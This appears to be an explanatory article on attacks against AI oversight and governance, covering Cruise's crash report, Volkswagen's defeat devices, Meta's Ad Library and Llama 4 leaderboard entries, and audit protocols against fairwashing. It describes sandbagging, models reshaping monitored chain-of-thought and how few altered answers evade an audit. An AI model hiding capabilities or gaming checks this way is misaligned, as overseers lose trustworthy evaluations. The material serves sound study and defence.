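# Adversarial attacks by humans and AI systems on oversight and governance

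## What is an attack on oversight or governance?

Governments, outside auditors and developers check artificial intelligence (AI) systems by testing them before release, monitoring them in use, auditing them and requiring reports when something goes wrong. An attack on oversight or governance defeats such a check, sometimes even though all the formal steps have been completed. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by the company Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after a human-driven car had thrown her into its path. The driverless car stopped, then pulled over with the woman underneath, dragging her more than 20 feet. US regulations required Cruise to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator, and to describe in writing what happened before, during and after the collision. Cruise's report, filed the next day,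 omitted the dragging, as the U.S. Attorney's Office set out in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (2024), and a further report ten days after the crash did not correct the omission.

Oversight means checking what an AI system or its developer does, with the power to intervene. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people both monitor a system and step in when it creates a risk. They warn that overseers who are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so provide only an illusion of control. Governance is wider and includes the laws, standards, company policies and institutions that determine what must be checked, who checks it and what follows from the result.

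An adversary is a person, organisation or AI system whose actions work against a check, whether or not it has intentions in the human sense. An attack on oversight is an action that makes a check report, permit or miss something it would not if it worked as designed. A vulnerability is a feature of the check that lets an attack succeed. In Cruise's case, the vulnerability was that the regulator got its written account of a Cruise car's crash from Cruise itself.

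A check has a stated criterion and a purpose, and a system can meet the first while defeating the second. In *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, Ferrara (2026) identifies the criterion as the score and the purpose as an accurate measurement of whatever the score stands for. This distinction explains how a model can defeat a check by doing badly on purpose, when a low score is the one that passes. Some regulatory frameworks impose extra scrutiny once a model shows a certain level of capability, and *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) points out that a model could escape this scrutiny by hiding the capability during a test. Researchers call this sandbagging.

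*AI Governance in Higher Education* (Weuts, Bleher and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a university course, sorts AI's operational failures by source: data, goals, generalisation to new situations, human use, and governance. It places attacks "by humans or other AIs" under governance, where failures can occur even if the system's data, goals and design are sound.

### What each check depends on

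Gaube and colleagues describe layers of oversight at increasing distance from the work, using a hospital as an example. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient provides real-time oversight. A system designer who watches for declining accuracy across many cases and retrains the system provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer who uses patient reports to order retraining provides compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. The radiologist can look at the scan, while the compliance officer mostly sees what other people recorded, and a government regulator is usually even further from the work.

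Pre-release tests depend on which model the developer submits and how that model answers. In April 2025 Meta submitted a model labelled "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard that compares chatbots head-to-head, where it briefly ranked second. According to Ferrara, the Llama-4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different version. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its submission policy as LMArena expected. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and revised the policy.

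Government testers also depend on developers, and are subject to politics as well. Agreements that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in May 2026 let the government evaluate models before public release, but only with developers' consent. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* summarises a 2026 order that calls for a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access before release to "other trusted partners". The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

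Governments can also restrict each other's access to AI models for testing. The Trump administration asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute before release, then reversed the decision, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Testers also don't always control where their findings go. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials at the US Commerce Department's centre for AI safety had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

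Once a model is in use, monitors and human overseers depend on logs, outputs and, increasingly, the model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. The developer controls the logs, but the model being monitored writes the reasoning. OpenAI reports that this reasoning is currently generally easy to interpret and monitor. It also warns that evaluations could overestimate how safe models are if models became able to reshape their reasoning when they know it is being monitored.

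External audits are often less independent than they look. EU laws such as the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which governs online platforms, increasingly require external assessments. Yet *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) shows, drawing on earlier research, that the provider can bias the training data it discloses, the explanations its system gives and the answers the auditor receives. The paper also cites a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook, during which the algorithm under study changed without notice. Transparency tools have a similar weakness. In *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) point to restrictions that X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta placed on the software interfaces researchers use to collect data, and to inconsistencies in the public database where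 platforms record their moderation decisions under the DSA. The inconsistencies do not show that any platform meant to mislead.

Reporting duties hand the regulated company still more control, since it decides what to count and writes the account. Burnat and Davidson simulate a firm that reports a rate, such as the share of moderation decisions that were correct, over 12 rounds. On the rounds it audits, the auditor learns the true rate and flags the report if

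|reported rate − true rate| > ε + 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

where r is the reported rate, n the number of cases behind it and ε any tolerance the regulator allows. The square-root term is there to forgive honest sampling noise, and it is also the vulnerability. Take a reported rate of 50% and no extra tolerance. With 1,000 cases the auditor flags any gap above about 3.1 percentage points; with 100 cases the limit rises to about 9.8. A firm that overstates its rate by 5 points fails on the large sample and passes on the small one, so it has a reason to report on fewer cases. If it knows the audit schedule it has an easier option, which is to report honestly on audited rounds and overstate on the others. The simulation is synthetic and gives no estimate of how often real firms do either.

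Rulemaking also depends on information, much of it from outside government. Weuts and colleagues describe how the EU AI Act gives its regulators an advisory forum of outside stakeholders and a panel of scientific experts. The companies that build AI systems often know the most about them, and they choose what information to contribute.

Laws themselves can contain vulnerabilities. *Legal Zero-Days* (Sadler and Sherburn, 2025) takes its title from the term for software flaws that defenders have not yet discovered. It defines a legal zero-day as a new discovery about existing law that takes effect without litigation, comes from outside the legal system, causes serious disruption and takes weeks or months to repair. For example, Australia's constitution had barred dual citizens from parliament since 1901. In 2017 it emerged that sitting members, including the deputy prime minister, held second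 citizenships under other countries' laws, and the disruption lasted about 18 months.

Sadler and Sherburn also had lawyers plant flaws in real legislation. In one case, small changes to definitions exempted conduct that the law was meant to prohibit, though the definitions still read like plain English. The best of six AI models found 10% of the planted flaws, but the models dated from mid-2025, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

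### Attacks on a model and attacks on the check

Computer scientists have many terms for attacks on AI, but most of them don't describe attacks on oversight or governance. NIST's taxonomy of March 2025, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, sorts attacks on models by the attacker's goal. Availability attacks keep other users from getting timely service. Integrity attacks make the system perform wrongly, as when an altered image causes a vision system to classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Privacy attacks extract training data or details of the model, and misuse attacks get around a developer's restrictions on harmful uses. The taxonomy covers "deliberate interference" and leaves out flaws that cause failures without an adversary.

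In all of these, the model is the target. An attack on oversight instead targets the auditor, the regulator or the procedure, and the model may work exactly as its developer wishes.

The attacker's access to the model also differs. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish "black-box" attackers, who can do little more than send queries, from "white-box" attackers, who know the training data and the model's design. They treat the white-box attacker as a worst case, useful for stress tests. But a developer under audit normally has this knowledge of its own model, while the auditor can often only send queries. The two fields overlap when an AI tool does the checking. Instructions hidden in a document could mislead a model that reviews documents for a regulator, which would be an attack on both the model and the regulator's oversight.

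Attacks on oversight and governance fall into five classes, and a single case can belong to more than one:

- Falsified evidence: the checker sees something unrepresentative of normal behaviour, as when Volkswagen's software recognised an emissions test and reduced emissions for its duration.
- Scope avoidance: someone arranges conduct, or describes it, so that it falls outside a rule's definitions, thresholds or territory.
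- Flooding: a procedure receives more submissions than its staff can read or authenticate.
- Deception of the checker: the attack works on the person or AI tool that does the checking.
- Breach of test boundaries: an AI system under test acts outside the limits that the testers set.

### Loopholes, lobbying, negligence and error

Many actions expose the same vulnerabilities without being attacks. When a company uses a loophole lawfully and is open about the facts, the check works as designed and the design is at fault. For example, Weuts and colleagues note that it is unclear whether the EU's Digital Services Act treats AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) as search engines or as online platforms, which have different duties. A provider would be attacking oversight if it misdescribed its product to get into the less demanding category, but not if it openly argued for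 that category.

Arrangements are hard to classify when every reported fact is true but the only purpose is to stay below a threshold. They meet the written criterion but defeat its purpose. Whether they count as attacks seems to depend on whether legislators meant to let companies arrange their activities to stay below the threshold, which legislators often leave unclear.

Open lobbying may well reduce oversight more than fraud does, but it is not an attack, because officials know who is speaking and can discount the argument accordingly. Fraud that uses false names or invented supporters prevents officials from knowing who is speaking.

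Developers can do similar damage by mistake. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally let the chain of thought affect the reward, the score used to train a model, for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI has a policy against this because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to leave out the incriminating parts. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Anthropic made a similar mistake, which exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function and affected its Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* argues that an earlier error in training Opus 4.6 should have led Anthropic to rework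 its procedures. This is a charge of negligence, which doesn't require that anyone intended to weaken monitoring.

### Why intent is hard to establish

Whether an action is an attack or an accident therefore depends on the reason for it, and a company's reasons are hard to establish. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which interviewed 88 employees and contractors and examined more than 200,000 documents to review the company's conduct. It found that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before Cruise's meetings with officials on 3 October. It also found that Cruise had played, or tried to play, a video of the dragging, and that connection problems had probably disrupted the video in three meetings. The findings, which Cruise published in January 2024, blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and concluded that the evidence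 to date did not establish an intent to mislead.

Ten months later, Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation. It agreed to a $500,000 fine under a deferred prosecution agreement, which suspends the charge while the company meets certain terms. The review had concentrated on the briefings, whereas the charge concerned the written record, so the two outcomes do not flatly contradict each other. Still, the review's investigators had failed to establish intent despite having far more access than an ordinary auditor.

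Courts can address this by attributing an employee's acts, or a senior officer's intent, to the company, as Mukherjee and Chang (2026) explain in *Operational Agency*. But someone must still show what the employee did or the officer intended.

For AI systems, even the meaning of intent is unclear. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) observes that an AI agent traditionally cannot bear criminal responsibility because it lacks legal personhood, intent, capacity and knowledge. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine a system's goal-directedness as a proxy for intent, to trace fault back to the people who built or used it. Researchers face a similar problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) holds that a deceiver must both give false information and privately keep an accurate picture of the truth. It advises caution with words like "deceive" when an experiment cannot show both.

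One alternative is to define intent by its function. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition by Ward and colleagues, under which an agent causes an outcome intentionally if that outcome is the reason it chose its course of action. For example, if a developer builds a special version of its model for a safety test, and would not have done so if a good result were certain anyway, then it intended the good result. Under this definition, OpenAI's grading accident was unintentional, because weaker monitoring was not a reason the company trained its models as it did. The definition applies to software as well as to people, but it requires knowledge of what the system would have done otherwise, which may be as hard to obtain as a company's internal email.

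Ferrara defines a "defeat device" without reference to intent. A system contains one if some feature of the input distinguishes tests from normal use, the system's behaviour changes with that feature without anyone declaring it, and the change improves the result on the stated criterion. An engineer may have installed the mechanism, or it may have emerged in training. An auditor can check for these conditions from the outside by varying inputs and comparing outputs. Ferrara's definition also covers accidents, such as a model whose training data happened to include the test questions. After finding a defeat device, a regulator can refuse to rely on the score, but it would still need evidence about a person or a company to punish anyone.

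## How have companies changed what inspectors see?

The term "defeat device" comes from American car regulation. The Clean Air Act forbids manufacturers to fit parts that "bypass, defeat, or render inoperative" a vehicle's emission controls. Since the 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has accused manufacturers of fitting such parts, including Volkswagen in 1973 and seven makers of heavy diesel engines in 1998 (Yacobucci, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, 2015).

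These methods work because inspectors look at samples. They run a car through a laboratory test, or type some searches into a database, and assume that what they didn't check is similar. A company that can tell which cases inspectors will check can improve only those, which usually costs far less than improving everything.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the US market, where the EPA was cutting the permitted emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog, by more than 90%. Changes to a diesel engine that reduce NOx tend to increase soot or fuel use. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the engineers realised that they could not meet the new limit with a car that enough customers would want, and decided to cheat the test with software.

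Regulators measured emissions while a car drove in place on rollers, called a dynamometer. The car followed a pattern of speeds that the government publishes. Volkswagen's software recognised the pattern and ran the emission controls fully. In ordinary driving it cut them back, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and reportedly installed the software in 11 million vehicles worldwide.

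Around 2012, parts in some of the cars began to fail, and engineers suspected that the test mode was putting too much stress on the exhaust system. Volkswagen responded in 2014 by making the software better at recognising tests, so that the cars would spend less time in the cleaner mode. It also updated cars already on the road, and told regulators and customers that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

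Two official programmes checked cars after sale, and neither found a problem. Manufacturers ran one, and the EPA ran the other at its own laboratory, testing only a few dozen vehicles a year. Yacobucci adds that the European system, which relied more on government testing before sale, also missed the software. Government testing did not help as long as the software could recognise the test.

The discovery came from engineers at West Virginia University, hired by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, to measure the emissions of three diesel cars on real roads. They fitted the cars with portable instruments and drove them on highways, in cities and up and down mountains in California (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They also had two of the cars tested on a dynamometer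 at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. Their report did not name the models, but later slides from the university's emissions centre, CAFEE (2019), did. The NOx limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory (g/km) | NOx on the road, average by route (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 | 0.61 to 1.51 |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 | 0.34 to 0.82 |
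| BMW X5 | not tested | 0.05 to 0.41 |

Both Volkswagens passed comfortably in the laboratory. On the road, the Jetta emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much as it had in the lab, and the Passat roughly 20 to 50 times as much.

The researchers could rule out several innocent explanations. They had run their portable instruments alongside the laboratory's on the Passat, and the two overall NOx readings differed by less than a fifth. The engines were warm at the start of each road test, which should have lowered emissions, and none of the cars showed a fault code. But the BMW, which otherwise stayed close to the limit, emitted about ten times the limit on the mountain route, so a high reading on the road did not by itself prove cheating.

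Thompson and colleagues did not allege cheating. They took the clean laboratory results as further confirmation that the Volkswagens were working as intended, and suggested engineering reasons for the Passat's emissions, such as an undersized catalyst. To find the real reason, the Californian regulator, working with the EPA, tested cars itself and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. For more than 18 months, Volkswagen employees used data and presentations to blame innocent technical problems. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September 2015.

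Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods by means of false statements, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*. It agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil payments. With earlier settlements of $14.7 billion and $1 billion, the total cost in the United States was about $20 billion. The company also had to start testing its cars on the road, with the type of portable equipment that had exposed it. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen for defeat devices in addition to running its standard test, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

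Individual responsibility has been harder to settle. A US grand jury indicted six Volkswagen executives and employees. In Germany, criminal trials were still going on in November 2026, and Brahmann (2026) writes in *VW-Dieselskandal* that the question of responsibility remains open. In October 2026, a German court voided a 2021 settlement between Volkswagen and Rupert Stadler, the former head of its subsidiary Audi (ntv, *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler*, 2026).

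### Meta's Ad Library

A company can change what inspectors see without special software if it can work out where they look. In 2024 Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, including fake celebrity endorsements made with AI. Meta, which owns both platforms, feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that doing this worldwide would cost about $2 billion and up to 4.8% of revenue.

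In December 2025, Reuters used internal documents to describe how Meta responded to pressure over scam ads (carried by Interaksyon as *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers*, 2026). Meta's public database, the Ad Library, lets anyone search the ads on its platforms by keyword. Meta staff noticed that Japanese regulators were using these searches as a "simple test" of how well the company dealt with scams.

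The staff then identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan used most often to find scam advertisements. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted whatever looked fraudulent, from the library and from the platforms. In the documents they described this as managing the "prevalence perception" of scams, and said they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Within a few months they reported finding fewer than 100 scam advertisements in a week, and none in the last four days.

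A prominent Japanese legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were already decreasing. As of December 2025, Japan had not imposed the verification rules that Meta feared. The responsible ministry declined to comment, so it isn't known whether the cleaner search results influenced the decision.

Meta went on to use the clean-up elsewhere, adding it to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators in markets including the United States, Europe, India, Australia, Brazil and Thailand. It compiled keyword lists for each country "to mimic what regulators may search for". It also changed the library so that searches showed only active advertisements by default, which hid scams that Meta had already blocked. Other parts of the playbook, such as offering voluntary verification and asking regulators for more time, are closer to ordinary lobbying.

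Meta spokesperson Andy Stone rejected the accusation, saying that removing scam advertisements from the library is not misleading because Meta removes them from its platforms at the same time. He also said that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% over the past year, and that verification works best alongside other measures.

Stone is right that the deletions were real, but they could still have made the searches misleading about the rest of the platform. If a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and regulators' usual searches find 500 of them, deleting those 500 removes every scam the regulators would see but only 5% of the total.

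Evidence from outside the targeted searches could show which reading is right. An investigator could randomly sample the advertisements shown to Japanese users before and after the clean-up, or compare the keywords on Meta's list with similar ones that weren't on it. If scams fell about as much for the unlisted keywords as for the listed ones, Meta was enforcing its rules broadly, but if they fell mainly for the listed ones, it was mostly improving the test result. The drop in user reports somewhat supports Meta, but the figure comes from the company itself and doesn't separate the searches regulators used from the rest.

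Taiwan's government now collects its own data on fraudulent advertisements, using an AI system that scans advertisements on Meta's platforms and a portal where citizens can report fraudulent ones. After it required platforms to verify all advertisers, its digital ministry reported that investment scam advertisements had fallen by 96%. In Meta's own tests, verification led to a smaller immediate reduction, of up to 29%, in the markets that required it. The tests also showed that advertisements blocked in Taiwan ran more often in other countries, so measuring only one country can overstate how much fraud has fallen overall.

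### Entries to AI leaderboards

AI developers can influence a test by choosing what to submit, as Meta did when it entered a special version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena (originally Chatbot Arena, now Arena). The leaderboard calculates each model's score from users' votes between two anonymous answers.

Meta partly disclosed the special version. Its launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version". The rules did not specifically forbid customised entries, as heise online noted in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, but Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. In the comparisons Arena published, the model consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).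 The publicly released version ranked far lower when Arena tested it, in 32nd place according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

Companies can also test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this practice in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using about 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. To find unannounced models, they collected about 5,800 comparisons between January and March 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. Providers could withdraw a variant without publishing its score.

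This can raise a company's score even if all of its variants are equally good. Each variant's measured score varies by chance around its true quality, because only some users vote on it. For N variants with measured scores s₁ to s_N,

expected value of max(s₁, …, s_N) > expected value of a single score

as long as N is at least 2 and the scores vary at all.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a model from the AI company Cohere. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response* that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company that publishes the higher score is taking advantage of the noise.

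The gain from noise alone is probably small. With margins of plus or minus about 21 points, picking the better of two identical copies would add about 6 points on average. Arena estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new users vote. Singh and colleagues also simulated larger gains, but Arena objected that the size of those gains depended on how much variation in scores the researchers had assumed. A few extra points can move a model past close rivals but would not make a weak model a leading one.

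Companies have more to choose from when their variants really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, both of which had done well in the company's internal tests, scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them, although their margins of error overlapped slightly. Arena considers gains from picking the best variant legitimate, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. This defence is reasonable if voters reward the qualities that users need and the company releases the version that won, which Meta did not do with Llama 4.

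Private testing also gives companies more of the questions that Arena's users ask. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70% raised its win rate on a related benchmark from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that this benchmark is a fixed set of 500 questions, with answers judged by an AI. The researchers report that the benchmark's results correlate closely with Arena's. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that a model can learn to suit this kind of test, but it doesn't show how many places a company would gain on the live leaderboard.

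The two sides also disagree about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew about the option. Arena said it had published its policy in March 2024 and any provider could use it. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared less often than proprietary ones.

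Because Arena allows private testing, picking the best variant is closer to using a loophole than to falsifying evidence. Entering one model and releasing another under nearly the same name is closer to falsification, and Arena's rules are now stricter about it. To get a score at launch for a model it is offering early on Arena, a company must confirm in writing that the model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

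The rules on private testing have changed less. Singh and colleagues had recommended that Arena publish every score and limit each provider to a small number of variants at a time, for example three. In May 2025 LMArena instead introduced a "provisional" label for scores where a company had tested more than 10 models in parallel, which applied until 2,000 new votes had come in. In September 2025 it began to mark the score of any model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until it had enough new votes, according to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). The current policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test multiple variants, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. New votes correct for lucky scores, but they don't show how many versions a company tried or whether it chose the winner for its style.

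### How the discrepancies came to light

| Case | How the company could anticipate the test | Who found the discrepancy | Independent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | The government published the driving pattern | University engineers hired by the ICCT | Portable instruments on public roads |
| Meta's Ad Library | Staff identified the searches that people used to find scams | Reuters, from internal documents | None in the Reuters report |
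| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta chose which version to enter | Members of the public, then Arena | Votes on the released version |
| Private variants | Companies saw scores before deciding what to publish | Researchers from Cohere and several universities | Their own sample of comparisons, and test entries |

The road tests and the votes on the released Llama 4 were persuasive because they measured the same thing as the original test, on the product that customers received. Japan's regulators had no equivalent test for scam advertisements. They relied on a search tool that Meta built and controlled. What Meta's staff had done became public only because Reuters saw internal documents, and regulators can't count on that happening again.

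Independent measurement can be inexpensive. The West Virginia engineers received about $69,000 for their project, a tiny fraction of what Volkswagen later paid. But "serendipity played a major role", according to the CAFEE slides, and neither the engineers nor the ICCT was looking for a defeat device. The ICCT had started its wider investigation after reports that some European diesel cars passed their tests and then polluted far more on the road.

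## How can an auditor tell that answers were altered for the audit?

The engineers who exposed Volkswagen could drive the cars themselves, but an auditor checking whether a bank's AI model discriminates usually has to send test applications to the company that runs the model and rely on the answers it sends back. Regulators generally announce audits beforehand, so the company can give the auditor different answers from the ones its customers get. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) calls it fairwashing when a platform changes its answers to the regulator to look fair but treats everyone else as before. To detect this, the auditor needs some evidence of how the model behaves outside the audit.

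### How few answers a provider has to change

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, works out the simplest case, in which a model answers yes or no. In a black-box audit the auditor sends n queries and sees only the answers. Each query concerns a member of one of two groups, such as men and women. The demographic parity gap is

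d = share of yes answers in one group − share of yes answers in the other

If a provider approves 60% of men and 50% of women for loans, d is 0.10. The provider passes if |d| is no larger than ε, a tolerance the auditor chooses. The measure is easy to manipulate because it does not depend on whether applicants could repay. The provider can approve any additional women it likes until the gap is small enough.

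Suppose the smaller group in the audit has n_min members. Changing one answer in that group moves its approval rate by 1/n_min, and no single change anywhere else moves the gap by more. To get rid of the excess gap, the provider therefore has to alter at least

m = (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up

answers. With 400 queries in two equal groups, n_min is 200, and an excess gap of 0.01 takes only 2 altered answers. If the smaller group makes up a tenth of the queries, one is enough.

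The auditor's protection is to include some verification queries, whose true answers it already knows. It might have obtained them earlier by using the company's public service as an ordinary customer. If the answer given in the audit differs, the auditor has caught the provider. The chance of this is

P = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

where k is the number of verification queries and m/n is the share of answers that the provider altered. The provider may recognise some verification queries and leave them alone, so q stands for the chance that it fails to recognise one. The product q × m/n is then the chance that a single verification query exposes the provider, and raising the remainder to the power k gives the chance that none of them does.

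In the example, with 5 verification queries and q = 0.8, the auditor has about a 2% chance of detecting altered answers. For a 50% chance, the auditor would need about 173 verification queries, more than two-fifths of the audit, and collecting answers independently is expensive.

The example is somewhat alarmist, because a gap of 0.01 is well within the chance variation of a 400-query sample. An honest provider whose model was that far over the limit would pass nearly half the time by luck. Hiding an excess gap of 0.10 takes 20 altered answers, and 5 verification queries would catch that about 18% of the time, so a provider hiding serious discrimination would still usually go undetected.

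### Hiding the questions

Meta could clean up the searches that Japanese regulators ran because it knew which ones they were. Godinot and colleagues propose a protocol that keeps this information from the provider:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large candidate set, for example 2,000 loan applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all of them. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code that commits it to those answers without revealing them.
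3. The auditor picks 400 applications at random, adds its verification queries, and encrypts its requests for the answers.
4. The provider performs a calculation that combines each encrypted request with the whole table of answers. The result is also encrypted, and only the auditor can read it.
5. The auditor checks that the results match the digest, measures the gap and compares the verification answers with the ones it already had.

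Steps 3 and 4 use a technique called private information retrieval, so the provider never learns which answers the auditor looked at. The auditor never sees the other 1,600 answers, which may reassure a company that regards its model's behaviour as a trade secret. Retrieval was fast, taking about a millisecond from a small table and under four seconds from one of 8 gibibytes.

The provider now has to make the whole candidate set look fair. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random sample of 400 may turn out larger than the gap in the full set. If the provider accepts a risk δ of failing, the paper's theorem gives the number of altered answers as

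m = (|d_C| − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ)/n_min)) × N_min, rounded up

where d_C is the gap in the candidate set and N_min is the size of the smaller group there. The square root is the safety margin. Take 2,000 candidates in two equal groups, the same excess gap of 0.01 and a 95% chance of passing. The margin is about 0.21, so the provider alters 220 answers instead of 2. The detection formula, with m/N in place of m/n (N being the number of candidates), gives 37% instead of 2%.

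Godinot and colleagues claim more for this apparently large improvement than their theorem supports. They write that the protocol forces a deceptive provider to alter many more answers. They prove that 220 altered answers are enough to pass with 95% probability, but not that fewer would fail, and a less cautious calculation shows that fewer would be enough. A refinement in the paper's appendix, which accounts for the 400 applications coming from a finite set of 2,000, lowers the number to 198. If approval rates are near 50% and the tolerance is 0.10, the usual bell-curve approximation puts it at roughly 84, for a detection rate of about 16%.

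A provider willing to risk failing could alter even fewer answers. Altering 10 would bring the candidate set's gap down to the tolerance and give it about an even chance of passing. Ten answers out of 2,000 is the same share as 2 out of 400, so the chance of detection would again be 2%. Making the set five times larger therefore does not by itself help the auditor. The auditor gains only from the extra answers a provider alters as a safety margin, and their number depends on how sure of passing the provider wants to be.

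The figure of 220 also assumes a very lax audit. The provider has to bring the gap down to the tolerance minus the margin, which is impossible if the tolerance is below about 0.21. By comparison, *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro et al., 2025) uses a common American rule of thumb that the lower approval rate must be at least 80% of the higher one. No model with a gap above 0.20 can satisfy that rule. With a realistic tolerance, the most the provider can do is remove the gap from the candidate set and hope that the gap in the sample happens to fall within the tolerance.

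This happened in the paper's tests on real data. The researchers trained models on records of credit card clients, on COMPAS (data about US defendants and whether they reoffended) and on HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. The candidate set was twice the size of the audit set, and the simulated provider tried to hide half of its gap. The detection rates below are for 50 verification queries.

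| Data and groups | Original gap | Smaller group's share | Altered answers: ordinary / hidden set | Detection: ordinary / hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, gender | 0.028 | 40% | 38 / 152 | 20% / 36% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.009 | 46% | 14 / 56 | 8% / 15% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 19% | 20 / 79 | 44% / 68% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 34% | 39 / 156 | 68% / 90% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 8% | 7 / 26 | 1.5% / 2.8% |

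Hiding the audit set roughly doubled detection in most settings, but much of this follows from how the researchers set up the comparison. In all seven settings, the safety margin was larger than the tolerance. The figures for the hidden set are therefore based on removing the whole gap, and those for the ordinary audit on removing half of it. Removing the whole gap means altering twice the share of answers.

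Detection on HateDay was very weak, partly because the gap was tiny. But the credit data for marriage had a similar gap, and there the hidden set led to detection 15% of the time rather than 2.8%. The main difference is that the two groups in the credit data were almost equal in size. Godinot and colleagues recommend that auditors choose the candidates so that small groups make up a larger share. The number of verification queries mattered at least as much as hiding the set. With 5 queries instead of 50, the best result in any setting was 21%.

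The protocol's designers acknowledge a further limit, which is that the provider knows all the candidates and can treat them differently from real customers' cases. Only the verification queries can reveal this. The auditor wouldn't need a list of candidates if it could send encrypted questions straight to the model, but running a model on encrypted inputs is still too slow for most audits.

### What the auditor knows in advance

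Verification queries are one form of private knowledge that auditors can use. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider another, a set of cases the auditor has labelled itself, such as people whose employment status it knows. The auditor checks whether the provider's answers are fair and whether they are about as accurate as a competent model's should be, because a provider that changes answers to close a fairness gap will usually get more of them wrong.

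The auditor has to keep the cases secret from the provider. A provider that knows them can submit answers that look both fair and accurate, if such a set of answers exists. This rules out well-known public datasets, which are the easiest for an auditor to obtain.

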